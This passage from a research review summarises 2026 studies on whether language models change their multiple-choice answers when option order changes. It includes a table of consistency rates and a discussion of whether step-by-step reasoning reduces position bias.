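The most direct evidence on the models of autumn 2026 comes from an October study, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). (This is a different Song from the two who worked on questionnaires.) The study tested six language models and two versions of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, on 1,700 difficult exam questions. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders.

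The first column of results covers all 1,700 questions. The second covers the 487 that all eight models answered correctly in the original order.

| Model | Same answer in all eight orders | Right in all eight orders, on the 487 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.9% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.5–76.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63.5–76.5% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.5–76.5% | 92.6% |
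| Jev 1.13 | 59.1% | 85.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 57.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 46.0% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.0% | 69.6% |

Current models still change their answers when the option order changes, some much more than others. The second column fits the ceiling effect. GPT-6.1-sol went wrong at least once on only 1.6 percent of the questions that every model had first answered correctly, but it answered about a fifth of all the questions inconsistently.

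Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong answers 52 times. It changed its answer on 170 of the 1,700 questions, but the number it got right rose by only six.

But many of the changes had nothing to do with order. The researchers also asked each question eight times in its original order. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer every time on 82.0 percent of the questions, barely more than with reordering. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose at least two different options on 46.3 percent of the questions with repetition and 51.1 percent with reordering. Across the six language models, this share was 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition.

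Those increases are likely to understate the effect of order, because questions whose answers change by chance are already counted when the order stays the same. Suppose a model chooses an option 70 percent of the time in one order and 30 percent in another. In eight repeats of the first order, its answer has a 94 percent chance of changing at least once. With four repeats in each order, the chance is above 99 percent. That is a rise of about 5 points, even though order changes how often the model chooses the option by 40 points. Comparing how often a model chooses each option in each order would show the effect more clearly.

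Each option also kept its label when it moved. A model that always chose the same letter would therefore always choose the same content and look perfectly stable, so the study can't detect a pure preference for a letter.

Repeating the questions gave very different results for the Jev models. Jev 1.13 gave the same answer in all eight repeats on 84.9 percent of the questions, more than any of the language models, but gave the same answer across all eight orders on only 59.1 percent. Twelve models that imitate Jev were even more repeatable, at 91.9 to 100 percent, yet reordering changed many of their answers. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 never changed an answer when the order stayed the same, but gave the same answer across the eight orders on only 63.7 percent of the questions.

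### Does written reasoning help?

Li and colleagues found that telling a model to think step by step reduced the accuracy gap for six of the eight models. They also tested models trained to reason at length before answering, and describe them as nearly immune to position bias. On multiple-choice questions, the evidence for this comes from only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove.

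A model's accuracy can vary less across answer letters while its answers flip almost as often. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measured both for a Llama model. With reasoning, the spread of its accuracy across the four letters fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate only fell from 54.7 to 53.3 percent. The changed answers had become more evenly distributed over the letters. GPT and Claude models flipped less than Llama in the same study, but reasoning did not consistently make models more stable.

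More reasoning also failed to reduce other biases reliably. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar non-reasoning models, allowing the reasoning models up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart, and no model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned for longer. The study covers a range of cognitive biases, not just option order, so it is only indirect evidence against reasoning as a remedy for order effects.

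A model can even find the right reason for an answer and still change that answer when the options are swapped. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare a research design with a version containing an added flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects, and on some items it chose the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other. When it chose correctly on those items, its explanation identified the flaw 92 percent of the time.

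Even when models were right in both orders, several reported less confidence and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second. Stated confidence can therefore depend on order too, so it is a poor substitute for asking the question in both orders.

The effect of reasoning is less clear for attitude questions. Yazan turned reasoning off, as did Jang and colleagues, so their results don't show whether it would have made the answers more stable. On an exam, reasoning can lead a model to a right answer that holds in any order, but an attitude question may have no such answer if the model finds two opinions about equally convincing.
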